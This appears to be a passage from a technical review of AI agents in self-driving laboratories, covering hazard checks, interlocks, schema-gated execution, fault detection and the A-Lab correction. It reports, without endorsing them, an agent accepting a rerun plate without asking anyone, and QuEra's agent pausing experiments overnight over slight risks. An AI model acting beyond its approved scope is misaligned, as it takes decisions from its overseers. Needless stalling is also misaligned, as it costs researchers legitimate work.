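In the physical campaign, the researcher had asked for every well, so the agent chose only the order and the repeats. To test how well the agent could select wells itself, the researchers replaced the instrument with a simulator that returned the real plate's file for each well the agent chose. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, had the same tools and checks as before. A campaign succeeded if the agent named E4 as the best well.

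| Injections allowed | Campaigns | Campaigns that found E4 | Chance that a random choice of wells includes E4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 4% |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 7% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 14% |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 29% |
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 43% |
| 16 | 3 | 3 | 57% |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 71% |
| 24 | 3 | 3 | 86% |
| 28 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

In these 23 replays, the agent typically measured E4 at about its seventh injection, whereas a random order would reach it at injection 14.5 on average. Random choice would succeed in all three eight-injection campaigns only about 2% of the time, so the agent almost certainly did better than chance.

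Random order is a weak comparison because it ignores the layout of the plate. A technician could measure the lowest amount of each oxidant first, then the rest of the row that looked best. This rule would reach E4 at the ninth injection, because permanganate at 0.5 equivalents already shows more than five times as much dye as any other oxidant. Starting with the highest amount of each oxidant would reach E4 within six injections, and neither rule needs a language model. Liu and colleagues say that fixed schedules, simple search rules and Bayesian optimisation would be fairer comparisons, but they leave those tests for later.

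Under its instructions, the agent had to find the best amount of each oxidant and rank all six, as well as find the best well. With 12 or more injections, it always recovered the full ranking. But the simulator returned the same files that had produced the reference ranking, which included three oxidants too close to separate. Matching the reference order for those three shows that the agent read the files consistently, but it is little evidence of which oxidant is really better.

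When given 28 injections, enough for every well, the agent worked through the plate in sequence and reached E4 only at its 21st injection, although it had been told to use as few as possible. E4 is the 20th well counting row by row, so the agent was about as fast as it would have been with no strategy. Only one campaign had this budget and the result may be a fluke, but it suggests that a generous limit can change how an agent searches as well as how long it may continue. A chemist who wants the best condition quickly should probably set a tight budget and be ready to extend it, which makes a proper procedure for amendments more important.

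The agent's reasoning took 10–24 minutes per campaign for budgets of 8 to 24 injections, and each injection was assumed to take 15 minutes. Avoiding seven injections would therefore save 105 minutes, more than the reasoning took. On a plate reader that takes seconds per sample, measuring everything would be quicker.

### Checking for chemical hazards

The checks on the Toronto instrument covered how it was operated and would have let the agent measure a well regardless of its contents. The chemists who reviewed the design and filled the plate were the only protection against a dangerous mixture. This was reasonable for 0.2 mL reactions, but it would not be if an agent chose the reagents and a robot mixed them.

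An optimiser does not account for danger unless its objective or limits include it. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), a survey of autonomous research systems, gives the example of an "optimized" synthesis that is also explosive. Training data can also favour hazardous choices. According to the University of York's *York study warns AI synthesis tools could lock-in toxic solvent use* (2026), tools trained on chemical patents could make the field's old reliance on hazardous solvents harder to break. Such a tool will treat a solvent that appears in thousands of patents as reliable, even if it is hazardous.

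The simplest automated check looks up one substance at a time. ChemMCP, a set of chemistry tools that language models can call, includes such a check. OSU NLP Group's *safety check* describes its input as a single chemical, given by name or in a text notation for molecular structure. This kind of tool can warn that a compound is toxic or explosive, but looking up bleach and acid separately, both common laboratory supplies, would not reveal that they can release toxic chlorine gas when mixed in a waste bottle.

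A compatibility matrix shows which pairs of substances can be mixed safely. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes how VERID, Google's research prototype for biology, uses one in its simulator before any command reaches the robot. Mechanical rules block movements that risk a collision or cross-contamination, and chemical rules reject combinations of reagents that could react dangerously. The Toronto screen used ten stock solutions, so a chemist could review all 45 possible pairs. However, a matrix of pairs would miss any hazard that requires three solutions together, and ten solutions make 120 possible groups of three.

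The danger of a mixture also depends on the amounts. The largest dose of bleach in a Toronto well was 40 microlitres of a 0.2 molar solution, which would release about 0.2 mL of chlorine gas if acid converted all of it. A litre of the same solution would release nearly 5 litres, which could kill someone in a small room. A matrix that only lists forbidden pairs must treat both cases the same way, so it either blocks harmless experiments or permits potentially lethal ones.

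A language model can take amounts, temperature and the order of mixing into account, and can consider combinations that are not listed in a table. Liu and colleagues propose connecting their system to El Agente Seguro, a chemical-safety agent that would assess the hazards before a researcher approves the campaign limits. Yeonghun Kang and colleagues, including several of the same Toronto researchers, released El Agente Seguro in June 2026. One assessment per campaign would suit a fixed list of reagents, but an agent that can add reagents would need a new assessment each time it adds one.

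Language models also make mistakes about hazards. In LabSafety Bench, a collection of questions and laboratory scenarios by Yujun Zhou and colleagues, none of the 19 models tested scored above 70% at identifying hazards. Those models are old, and current ones probably do better. But even a good checker would produce many false alarms, because most proposals are safe. Suppose that 5 in every 1,000 proposals are dangerous, and that a checker catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. It would flag about 55 of every 1,000 proposals, about 50 of them by mistake, and would still miss one dangerous proposal for every 4,000 it checked. After dismissing that many false alarms, a chemist may review later warnings less carefully.

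One way to combine fixed rules with a language model's checks is to let the model add refusals but never remove them. The model may then waste time by wrongly refusing some proposals, but it cannot approve one that breaks a fixed rule, however persuasive its explanation is.

### Interlocks

The checks described so far are all software and depend on correct records and working sensors. A hardware interlock is a physical device that cuts the power or blocks a movement when a condition is not met. For example, an interlock keeps a centrifuge from spinning with its lid open, and a switch on a robot's enclosure stops the arm when someone opens the door. If the interlock is not connected to the network, neither an agent nor a bug in its software can alter it.

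If the temperature sensor slips out of a heating block with a software limit of 140 °C, it may read 25 °C while the block keeps getting hotter. The agent's request for 80 °C and the sensor reading are both below the limit, so the software does not intervene, and the controller keeps heating because the reading never reaches 80 °C. A thermal cut-out that trips at 160 °C has its own sensor and breaks the heater's circuit independently of the controller. The separate sensor is as important as the separate circuit, because a cut-out that relied on the slipped sensor would not trip either.

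Software limits can still make an interlock less likely to trip. *Safe-SDL* (2026), which proposes safety boundaries for self-driving laboratories, draws on ideas from self-driving cars and robotics. One is the operating domain, a precise description of the conditions in which a machine may act without a person. Another is the control barrier function, which restricts a machine more and more as it approaches a limit. For a block that must stay below 120 °C, one could define h = 120 − T, where T is the temperature, and require that

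dT/dt ≤ a × h

With a = 0.1 per minute, the block may warm by up to 6 °C a minute at 60 °C, but by only 1 °C a minute at 110 °C. This rule slows the heating before the block can overshoot. It depends on an accurate temperature reading, so it does not replace the thermal cut-out.

*PREVENT* (2025), which deals with mobile robots in chemistry laboratories, notes that laser scanners and force sensors can miss a dropped vial, a contaminated glove or a spill on the floor, so a robot permitted to carry a rack across the room could still drive through a puddle of solvent. Cameras can help. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary, depth and infrared cameras with a vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, to look for fires and for people without protective equipment. On data from a laboratory with three mobile robots, the system was 97% accurate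 at spotting possible hazards and 95% accurate at deciding what to do.

Those results are good enough for an additional check but not for an interlock. If the first figure means that the system misses 3 hazards in 100, it would miss one or two a year in a laboratory with one real hazard a week. A camera system is therefore most useful for hazards that nothing else can detect, with the cut-outs and door switches left in place.

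### Separating conversation from execution

The Toronto agent could discuss the chemistry freely but could use the instrument only through a few fixed kinds of request. *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly* (Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues, 2026) turns this separation into a general design. The language model has conversational authority, which means it interprets what the user wants, suggests actions and asks questions. Separate software has execution authority and runs an action only if it matches a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields a request must contain and the values they may take.

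In the yield campaign, the chemist could tell the agent to try "a bit hotter than last time", but the software would send no command to the heating block until the request included a temperature between 40 and 120 °C and a time between 10 and 120 minutes. If the time was missing, the software would return an error and the agent would ask the chemist for it. Because the completed request is exactly what will run, it is also convenient for a person to approve and for the laboratory to store.

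Many systems already check single requests in this way. Strickland and colleagues want the check to cover the whole plan, because steps that are valid separately can fail together. For example, if a pipette may dispense up to 1.5 mL at a time, a plan could add 1.2 mL to a 2 mL vial and later add another 1.0 mL. Each step would pass its own check, but the vial would overflow onto the heating block. Software that adds up the volumes across the plan would catch the error before the run starts. In their own example, a plan loads a table of data and then trains a model on a column that the table does not have.

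The schema must also be the only way for the agent to run anything. Many systems use schemas to describe their tools but still let the model write and run its own code, so the schema doesn't limit what the model can do. The budget change in Toronto was a similar bypass, but a person skipped the approval step there, and the agent's requests still went through the checks.

A schema limits the system to actions that somebody has already described. One materials company told Strickland and colleagues that about three-quarters of its formulation work recombines known ingredients with small changes, which suits a schema well. Schemas are least likely to cover new kinds of experiment, which are often the reason for building a self-driving laboratory. A schema also cannot establish that a well-formed request makes scientific sense. For example, 80 °C is a valid temperature entry even if there is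 no good reason to try it.

The evidence for the schema-gated design is thin so far. Strickland and colleagues interviewed 18 experts from ten organisations and had language models rate 20 existing systems for strict execution and flexible conversation. Only two systems scored at least 3.5 out of 5 on both. The models' ratings agreed closely, but models trained on similar text can share mistakes. The experts came from the customer network of Intellegens, the company that employs most of the researchers. The researchers have not measured how often a schema-gated system blocks a bad request, lets one through or refuses a good one, and they call testing a working version their most pressing next step.

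Other designs narrow the model's role further. In *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (2026), the model only fills in a structured statement of what the user wants. Conventional code builds the workflow from that statement, and people approve the workflow before it runs. This leaves less model-written text to check in the final plan, but the code can build only the kinds of workflow its programmers foresaw.

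*El Agente Gráfico* (2026) reports measurements of such a system, though only for computation. A language model makes scientific choices at set points in a graph of permitted steps, and ordinary software does everything between them. On six university-level exercises in quantum chemistry, the system performed better than the same group's earlier multi-agent system, cost 80% less to run and was 4.5 times faster. Strict execution therefore need not make an agent slower or more expensive. The two systems differ in their whole architecture, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from the stricter steps and how much from dropping the multi-agent design.

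Some tasks will not fit any graph. *El Agente Potente* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) describes a system for simulating atoms that uses strict graphs for standard calculations and a coding mode for unusual ones. The code it writes still calls the tested functions where they exist. In a simulation, a faulty script mostly wastes computer time. For physical work, the frozen protocol of the quantum-dot plate suggests a safer version of the same compromise, in which the agent writes freely but the finished file must pass its checks before anything runs.

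## Detecting physical faults while the loop runs

A request can pass every permission check and still go wrong once the equipment starts moving. The pipette may fail to pick up a tip, a seal may leak, or somebody may have loaded the plates in the wrong order. Detecting these faults requires comparing sensor readings with what should be happening. *A VLM-based Method for Visual Anomaly Detection in Robotic Scientific Laboratories* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same photograph of a test tube can be normal at one stage of a procedure and a sign of failure at another. Monitoring software therefore needs the current stage as well as the photograph to detect the failure.

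### Stopped lines, alarms and silent faults

Some faults, such as a jammed rack, stop the line until somebody clears them, which delays the work but adds no false results. Other faults raise an alarm while the equipment keeps running, for example when a heating block set to 80 °C reads 74 °C. The sample may still be usable, so a person or a program has to decide what to do with it.

A silent fault is a physical error that raises no alarm and leaves a normal-looking result. Four could easily occur in the yield campaign:

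- In a partial transfer, the pipette delivers 0.06 mL of catalyst solution instead of 0.1 mL. The reaction runs with 1.2% catalyst, but the record says 2%.
- A slow leak lets solvent escape from a badly sealed vial during heating, so the mixture becomes more concentrated than planned.
- The chromatograph's calibration drifts by half a point a day. By the fifth day, a yield looks 2 points worse than it would have on the first.
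- Vials 14 and 15 change places, and each gets the other's yield.

Whether a fault raises an alarm depends partly on the equipment. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) compares two classes of pipetting robot. Hamilton's machines record the pressure in every pipetting channel and compare it with an expected curve, so a missed transfer can raise an alarm. Tecan's have similar sensors, and robots of this class cost $100,000 to $300,000. The cheaper Opentrons OT-2, which is common in university self-driving laboratories, has no such monitoring, so the same missed transfer raises no alarm.

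A silent fault can also be part of the protocol, such as using one tip for both a sample and a control that must stay clean. A robot would carry out the steps perfectly and contaminate the samples. Setty and colleagues had five language models check 24 OT-2 protocols, 13 of which contained a planted error of this or another kind. All five models found every planted error. They also flagged two protocols from Opentrons tutorials that were presumed correct but did reuse tips. The models wrongly flagged between three and eight correct protocols without written rules, and between one and three when given a list of 22 rules.

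### How small failure rates add up

Suppose each sample goes through 20 steps and each step works 99.5% of the time. The chance that all 20 work is 0.995^20, or about 0.905, so roughly 10% of samples suffer a fault. In a campaign of 300 samples, about 29 are faulty. If monitoring catches nine in ten of these, about 3 go undetected.

| Each step works | Faulty samples out of 300 | Unnoticed if monitoring catches half | Unnoticed if monitoring catches nine in ten |
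|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 55 | 27 | 5 |
| 99.5% of the time | 29 | 14 | 3 |
| 99.9% of the time | 6 | 3 | Fewer than 1 |

In this example, cutting step failures by 80% helps as much as raising the detection rate from 50% to 90%. The calculation treats faults as independent, but many real ones are not. A bad bottle of catalyst, for example, spoils every sample that contains it.

Monitoring also produces false alarms. If it wrongly flags 5% of the 271 good samples, that adds about 14 warnings to the 26 correct ones, so about a third of all warnings are wrong.

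The 3 unnoticed faults do less harm in a fixed screen than in a closed loop. In a screen, they produce 3 wrong entries in a table of 300 but don't change which other experiments are run, and a reading of 20% looks odd among neighbours near 60%. In a closed loop, each result helps to choose later experiments, so a fault in sample 10 can affect the choice of the next 290. Setty and colleagues call this "corrupted data that compounds".

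A falsely low yield can be harder to correct than a falsely high one. After a false 85%, the loop keeps testing similar conditions, and the disappointing yields there give it a chance to correct the error. But if the best conditions would give 75% and a partial catalyst transfer gives 30%, the optimiser lowers its predictions for similar conditions and moves away, so it may never collect the results that would expose the mistake. The campaign could end with a best yield of 68% and data that look normal. Falsely low results are probably more common in this sort of campaign, because missing reagents and air bubbles mostly reduce yields. With luck, the 3 faults will fall among conditions that were poor anyway and do no damage.

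### What each check can reveal

No single check covers all the silent faults in the yield campaign.

| Check | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat and device status | A crashed program, a lost connection, a block at the wrong temperature | Anything that happens to the liquid |
| Camera | A missing plate or tip, the wrong rack, coloured liquid left in a tip | Colourless liquid, small volumes, a drifting calibration |
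| Weighing | A partial transfer, a leak | The wrong liquid, if its density is similar |
| Internal standard | A short injection, a failed transfer of the finished mixture | A reagent missing from the reaction |
| Blank | Contamination, material carried over from the last sample | A partial transfer in another vial |
| Known-answer sample | A drifting calibration | A fault in one other vial |
| Repeat | A one-off fault in the original run | A fault that happens every time |

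A heartbeat is a short message that a device's software sends to a monitoring program every few seconds. If the messages stop, the device has crashed or lost its connection. A pump that is drawing air instead of liquid can still send heartbeats, because its software is still running.

A balance accurate to 1 milligram would easily reveal the partial transfer, which leaves the vial about 40 milligrams too light. Weighing the sealed vial before and after heating would reveal a leak. The total weight of a 96-well plate shows that liquid is missing but not from which well, so the robot would have to weigh the plate after every addition.

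An internal standard is a known amount of another compound that the robot adds to every sample. The software calculates the yield from the ratio of the product peak to the standard peak. Suppose the robot adds the standard after the reaction, and a normal sample gives a product peak of 620 and a standard peak of 1,000, for a yield of 62%. If the instrument draws in half the usual volume, the peaks fall to 310 and 500. The calculated yield is still correct, and the small standard peak shows that the injection was too small. If the catalyst never reached the vial, however, the peaks might be 100 and 1,000. The standard peak looks normal, and the software reports a yield of 10%, which looks like the result of poor reaction conditions. The standard can also introduce an error, because if the robot adds 10% too little of it, a 62% yield appears as 69%.

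The position of controls on a plate also matters. A blank in one corner and a known-answer sample in the next corner would reveal that someone had loaded the plate backwards, because both readings would appear in the wrong wells. Two identical controls in opposite corners would not reveal this, because they would swap places and give the same readings. Controls also would not reveal that two vials had been swapped before the robot filled the plate, so barcodes are still useful.

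The faults a repeat can reveal depend on when it is run. Two copies of run 1 side by side can reveal a partial transfer in one of them. A copy of run 1 on the last day can also reveal drift, but the chemist would need the known-answer sample to tell whether the instrument or the reagents had changed.

If two checks each catch 70% of faults and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 91%. A balance and a camera might come close to that for partial transfers. Two cameras would catch fewer if the liquid is colourless, because both would miss the same faults.

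### What cameras catch

A fault does the least harm when it is found before the run starts. A person places the plates, tip racks and reservoirs on the robot's work surface, called the deck, and the robot then moves as if everything is in the right position. *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (Qiu, Kamrany and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the University of California, Los Angeles, that checks the deck at this step. A webcam outside an Opentrons Flex robot photographs the deck, and software identifies the object at each of 14 positions and compares the result with the protocol. The check takes about two seconds on a laptop. The system cannot stop the robot, so the operator has to notice the warning.

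In 29 frames of a correctly prepared deck, the checker gave the right status for 389 of 406 positions (95.8%), but more than half of the frames contained a false warning. Of the 17 errors, 15 concerned one aluminium block that the software confused with a similar one. In another test, the software misidentified the block in all 25 frames under one lighting condition and identified it correctly in all 25 under another, probably because of reflections. Taking more photographs from the same place in the same light would therefore not have helped.

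The deck was set up correctly in both tests, so the results measure false warnings, not how often the checker finds a real mistake. Qiu and colleagues also note that the checker cannot measure liquid volumes or detect a single missing tip or pipetting faults.

AEGIS, the system Setty and colleagues built at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago, monitors pipetting. A webcam in front of an OT-2 pipetting robot takes one picture a second. For each well, the software selects four pictures of the tip: drawing up liquid, moving, dispensing, and just after dispensing. A statistical model trained on a few dozen normal sequences flags any sequence it reproduces poorly. In live runs, it passes flagged sequences to a vision-language model, Claude Opus 4.7, which decides whether to pause the robot.

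The researchers tested the statistical model on stored pictures of planted faults, and then tested the whole system live with five runs per condition.

| Planted fault | Caught in stored pictures | Caught live |
|---|---|---|
| No tip | Not scored | 5 of 5 |
| No liquid drawn up | Not tested | 3 of 5 |
| No liquid dispensed | 5 of 6 | Not tested |
| Three-quarters of the liquid left in the tip | 3 of 3 | Not tested separately |
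| Half left in the tip | 2 of 3 | Not tested separately |
| A quarter left in the tip | 1 of 3 | Not tested separately |
| Other partial dispensing | 11 of 15 | Red dye 3 of 5, yellow dye 3 of 5, water 0 of 5 |
| Air bubble | 1 of 6 | Not tested |

The stored-picture test caught 23 of 36 faults (64%) and wrongly flagged 6 of 10 normal wells. Ten wells are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, but even half that rate would be a problem. Most of the wells in the test were faulty, so 79% of the warnings were correct. In the 300-sample campaign, where only 29 samples are faulty, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give about 18 correct warnings and 163 false ones. The second check by the vision-language model is therefore essential.

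Sending every sequence to the vision-language model raised live detection of partial dispensing to 5 of 5 for both dyes. It also raised the projected cost per plate from $1.63 to $10.33. Detection hardly improved for water, where the model caught 1 of 5 faults, with low confidence. For tips that had never drawn up any liquid, detection fell from 3 of 5 to 2 of 5. Such a tip looks the same after dispensing as one that has emptied normally, and the model tended to classify it as normal.

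The water result matters for chemistry because many solvents are also colourless. Small volumes are also difficult. With a pipette for volumes up to 20 microlitres, the statistical model caught only 31% of planted faults. The live system uses the first six wells of each run to adjust for the day's lighting, so it has to assume they are normal. It can tolerate one bad well among the six, but it would treat a fault that affects all of them as normal.

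A second stage of image checking can make false alarms much rarer. *BioMARS* (2025) describes a robotic biology laboratory in which a fast vision model screens each image and a vision-language model examines the suspicious ones. The second stage reduced the false-positive rate from 8.7% to 1.4%. If a similar system checked 20 steps for each of 300 samples, its 6,000 checks would still produce about 84 false alarms, compared with about 520 without the second stage.

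The accuracy of vision-language models also depends on what the prompt tells them to look for. Lin and colleagues collected 1,001 photographs from an automated silicone preparation, about half of them showing something wrong, and gave two models increasingly detailed descriptions of the step. Accuracy generally improved with more detail, but in one example a model judged a photograph correctly when told what to check and incorrectly when the prompt also described what counted as abnormal.

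Real faults are too rare to supply much training data, so researchers mostly stage or simulate them. *LabRobFail* (2026) takes simulation furthest, with more than 20,000 robot runs and 11 types of failure, including errors in grasping, movement and task logic. Simulated runs can test whether a model spots a dropped tube but, like digital twins, they are a weaker test for leaks and partial transfers.

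### Pilots with the Model Hardware Standard

Anthropic lists live fault detection among the benefits of the first projects with its Model Hardware Standard (MHS). Carnegie Mellon University ran the most direct test. According to *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of the partners' reports by the technology company noze, researchers deliberately created six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy plate reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved.

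Ordinary device status can reveal the busy reader, the two lost connections and the emergency stop. The missing and rotated plates are harder to detect, because a robot without a suitable sensor would carry on. Qiu and colleagues note that Tecan's own deck camera software cannot flag a plate rotated by 180 degrees. Six successes are a small sample, since a system that blocked only 60% of such faults would block six in a row about one time in 20. All six faults existed before anything moved, so the test did not cover partial transfers or leaks during a run.

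In the same pilot, the agent recovered from a poor first dose-response plate. The plate used concentrations up to 200 micrograms per millilitre. The signal levelled off at the top of the range, and the curve fitted the data poorly. The agent discarded the plate, halved the highest concentration and ran a fresh plate, then accepted the result without asking anyone.

*Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* (Buntz, 2026) describes a run at the drug company Genentech in which Claude adjusted pipetting speeds for a protein test. Claude recovered by itself when the robot failed to pick up a tip or detect liquid, but it mishandled bubbles. It at first retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. Human experts had to intervene. After they explained the cause, Claude moved to a clean well and mixed less for the rest of the run. The team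 then saved the lesson as instructions that the agent could reuse.

Outside chemistry, the quantum-computer company QuEra used Claude to write a script that returns a laser to its exact frequency after a disturbance. *Holding the Light* (QuEra, 2026) reports that the script succeeded in 695 of 700 trials. Because the laser can settle at a wrong frequency and look stable, the script also checks the wavelength against an absolute reference. It did not report any of the five failures as a success.

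### When to retry, skip, pause or call someone

The 300-sample campaign would produce about 40 warnings, including false alarms. If it lasted ten days, that would be about four a day, with at least one on most nights. Sisson describes graduate students at Berkeley's A-Lab answering such alerts from bed. Work there also stops when a starting powder runs out. Someone may be able to restart a program after checking a camera, but refilling a powder or cleaning up a spill usually requires a person in the room.

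A laboratory can decide in advance which faults justify waking someone.

| Response | When it makes sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The failed attempt changed nothing, and the cause will probably pass | The pipette missed a tip |
| Skip | The fault spoiled one sample but not the next | The robot dropped vial 14 |
| Pause | The fault could affect later samples, and waiting is harmless | The chromatograph stops responding between batches |
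| Call someone | The repair needs hands, the cause is unknown, or waiting is dangerous | A rack jams, or solvent spills near a heater |

A retry must start from an unchanged sample, as the Genentech bubbles show. The robot can try again after a missed tip because the liquid is as it was, but a second attempt in a foamy well starts in worse conditions than the first. Partial transfers also change the sample. If only 0.06 mL of an intended 0.1 mL has reached the vial, repeating the full transfer gives 0.16 mL. The robot could add the missing 0.04 mL if a balance had measured the shortfall. Otherwise it should start a new vial and record the old one as missing.

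Retries also need a limit. When several different recipes fail in a row, the agent should run one that has worked before on the same equipment. If that recipe fails too, the equipment is probably the cause, as it was with the leaking seals on Google's furnace. The agent should then run nothing more until someone has checked the equipment.

A pause can spoil samples if the software freezes everything. Suppose a camera fails ten minutes into a 30-minute reaction at 80 °C and nobody responds for six hours. If the block stays hot, the vial will have heated for more than six hours. The software should instead let the reaction finish, cool the vial to 25 °C and then wait, although this would not work for a mixture that keeps reacting at room temperature. AEGIS pauses the OT-2 at the end of the current well, on average 13 seconds after it detects a fault, which is too late to save the faulty well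 but soon enough to protect the next one.

A message is more useful if it proposes a repair. In an MHS pilot at Tetsuwan Scientific, which automates biology experiments, a camera found bubbles in a tube that a robot arm was holding. The system searched the laboratory's network for a device that could help and, according to noze, proposed on Slack that the arm move the tube to a centrifuge for a gentle spin. A person could approve that remotely. Reports of fires and injuries should go straight to a person. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues built a camera system that messages staff when it detects a possible fire or somebody lying on the floor.

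Some companies want laboratory systems to recover from faults without calling anyone at night. Automata (2026), which sells laboratory automation, says it has used MHS to recover from an error with no user involved. It lists loading mistakes and changes in run order as likely causes of failure, and warns that an error in an overnight cell culture could set a laboratory back by months. A successful demonstration is encouraging, but a laboratory would also need to know how often recovery fails and whether it ever makes things worse.

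An agent that asks for help too often can also waste a night. QuEra's agent often stopped for confirmation before actions it judged even slightly risky, and noze reports that some experiments stayed paused until morning. The team still preferred this to an agent with too little caution. A chemist could avoid some of the delay by approving specific recoveries before going home, such as fetching a new tip or starting a fresh vial, and setting a limit on each.

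## When automated analysis misidentifies what was made

A loop whose pumps, seals and sensors all work can still misidentify what is in a vial. In the dye example, the plate reader measured the absorbance correctly, but much of it came from a brown by-product. A search for new materials can also go wrong when the software identifies a substance correctly but treats it as new, even though chemists have known it for decades.

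| Claim | Meaning | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The measurement is good | The data come from this sample, and the instrument recorded them correctly | A known sample gives a wrong reading |
| The substance is identified | The data point to this compound and no other | Another compound, or a mixture, explains the data as well |
| The substance is new | Nobody has reported it before | An earlier report |

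The layered crystal from Google's furnace gave good measurements, and the team could make it repeatedly. Neither result establishes its atomic structure, which is still unconfirmed.

### X-ray diffraction and Rietveld refinement

In a crystal, a small block of atoms called the unit cell repeats in every direction. Chemists usually identify crystalline powders by X-ray diffraction. An instrument directs X-rays of a single wavelength at the powder and records how much comes off at each angle. Reflections from parallel layers of atoms reinforce one another when

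λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between layers and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. Charts plot the peaks against 2θ. Peak positions give the size and shape of the unit cell, and peak heights depend on which atoms sit where. With the usual copper X-ray source (λ = 1.54 ångströms), the strongest peak of magnesium oxide is at 42.9°. The layers in nickel oxide are 1% closer together, which moves the peak to 43.3°.

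A powder often contains several compounds, or phases, with overlapping peaks. Rietveld refinement is the standard way to separate them. A person or a program proposes a list of phases, and software calculates the pattern they would produce. It then adjusts the cell sizes, the amounts and the peak shapes until the calculated pattern is as close as possible to the measured one. A common measure of the remaining mismatch is

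Rwp = √[ Σ w (measured − calculated)² / Σ w (measured)² ]

The sums run over all the measured angles, and w gives more weight to the more precise points. A low Rwp means the proposed list of phases fits. Refinement cannot add a phase missing from the list, and a different list might fit just as well.

### Ordered and disordered crystals

Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both have the rock-salt structure, in which metal and oxygen atoms alternate. Suppose a crystal of this type has three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom. In an ordered version, nickel occupies the corners of each cube and magnesium the centres of its faces. In a disordered version, each of these positions has a 75% chance of holding magnesium and a 25% chance of holding nickel. A disordered mixture whose proportions can vary continuously is called a solid solution.

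The ordered version has an extra diffraction peak near 21.1°. Its height depends roughly on the square of the difference between the two metals' electron counts. For nickel and magnesium, this is (28 − 12)² = 256. In the disordered version, every metal position has the same average contents, so the difference is zero and the peak disappears. With tin and antimony, which have 50 and 51 electrons, the square would be only 1, and X-rays could hardly distinguish order from disorder.

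Databases of predicted materials mostly list ordered crystals, because the standard quantum-mechanical calculations require a whole atom at each position. These calculations also describe crystals at absolute zero, whereas heat favours disorder. At 1,000 °C, random mixing lowers the free energy by kT × (−Σ x ln x) per metal atom, where kT is the thermal energy, about 110 millielectronvolts (meV), and x is each metal's share. For a three-to-one mixture, this is 62 meV per metal atom, or 31 meV per atom once oxygen is counted. If ordering lowers the crystal's energy by less than that, the disordered version will tend to form in the furnace.

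### How the A-Lab chose, made and identified its materials

The A-Lab in Berkeley is the best-known test of automated identification. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The corrected version, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describes the method in detail.

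The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystals. The team started with entries marked "theoretical", meaning they had no match in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main collection of experimentally determined structures. Each target also had to be stable, or within 10 meV per atom of stable, relative to the lowest-energy mixture of competing compounds. The team excluded radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, and compositions that appeared in a handbook or in a data set drawn from more than 24,000 publications. That left 432 candidates, of which 146 were predicted to survive in air. The final targets were those with readily available starting powders.

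Machine-learning models trained on 33,343 published procedures proposed up to five recipes per target. Szymanski and colleagues give the example of a magnesium nickel phosphate in their supplementary notes. The first recipe used the most common starting powder for each element. For the second, the software found a similar known compound, barium magnesium phosphate, and used its ingredients, with nickel oxide in place of the barium source. Another model set the temperature at 900 °C.

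Robots weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol and ceramic balls, and dried the slurry. They heated the samples in a furnace, up to eight at a time, and held them at the chosen temperature for four hours. They then ground the products and took an eight-minute X-ray scan of each.

Two programs then analysed the scan. The first, a neural network, compared it with simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds containing the same elements. The second carried out the Rietveld refinement. Its developers had trained it on eight patterns from a single compound, lithium manganese oxide, and rewarded it for lowering Rwp. In tests on three two-phase mixtures, it found roughly the right proportions.

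If the target made up more than half of the product, the laboratory stopped working on it. Otherwise an algorithm called ARROWS3 took over. It assumes that solids react two at a time, and that a recipe stalls if its early reactions release most of the available energy, leaving little to drive the last step.

The search for a calcium iron phosphate, CaFe₂P₂O₉, went as follows:

1. Four literature-based recipes at 1,100 °C gave glassy samples with little of the target.
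2. ARROWS3 repeated them at 800 °C to see what formed along the way. All four produced the same two phosphates, from which the last step would release only 8 meV per atom.
3. It proposed two combinations of starting powders that it had not yet tried. One followed the same route as before, but the other gave peaks that matched no known phase.
4. At 900 °C, the second combination formed a different intermediate, with 77 meV per atom left to drive the last step.
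5. At 1,000 °C, it gave the target with a yield of 75%, and the search stopped.

If two recipes produced the same intermediates at low temperature, ARROWS3 tested only one of them at higher temperatures. This reduced the number of experiments needed for a target by up to 80%.

### What the correction changed

In January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published an *Author Correction*, which changed the paper as follows.

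| | 2023 paper | After the 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made | 41 (71%) | 36 (63%) |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 4 |
| Not made | 17 | 17 |
| Made with literature-based recipes | 35 | 30 |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |
| Description in the title | "novel materials" | "inorganic materials" |

The team removed one target, a zinc chromium iron oxide, because its data had been in the training set by mistake. In four other cases, X-ray diffraction could not distinguish the target from known phases.

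The feedback step contributed less than the term "closed loop" might suggest. Literature-based recipes alone produced 30 of the 57 targets. ARROWS3 improved the yield for nine targets, including six that the first recipes had not produced at all. These six brought the total to 36, so feedback succeeded for about a quarter of the 23 targets for which the first recipes clearly failed. For another 11 targets, the reactions were too slow, and the algorithm could not choose the usual remedies, such as regrinding the powder and heating it again. People tried these remedies by hand and obtained two more compounds.

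All these figures depend on what counts as making the target.

### The case against the 2023 claim

*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, by Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) at Princeton University and University College London, re-examined the A-Lab's published patterns. Its argument has five steps:

1. Anyone who claims a new material must explain how it differs from known ones.
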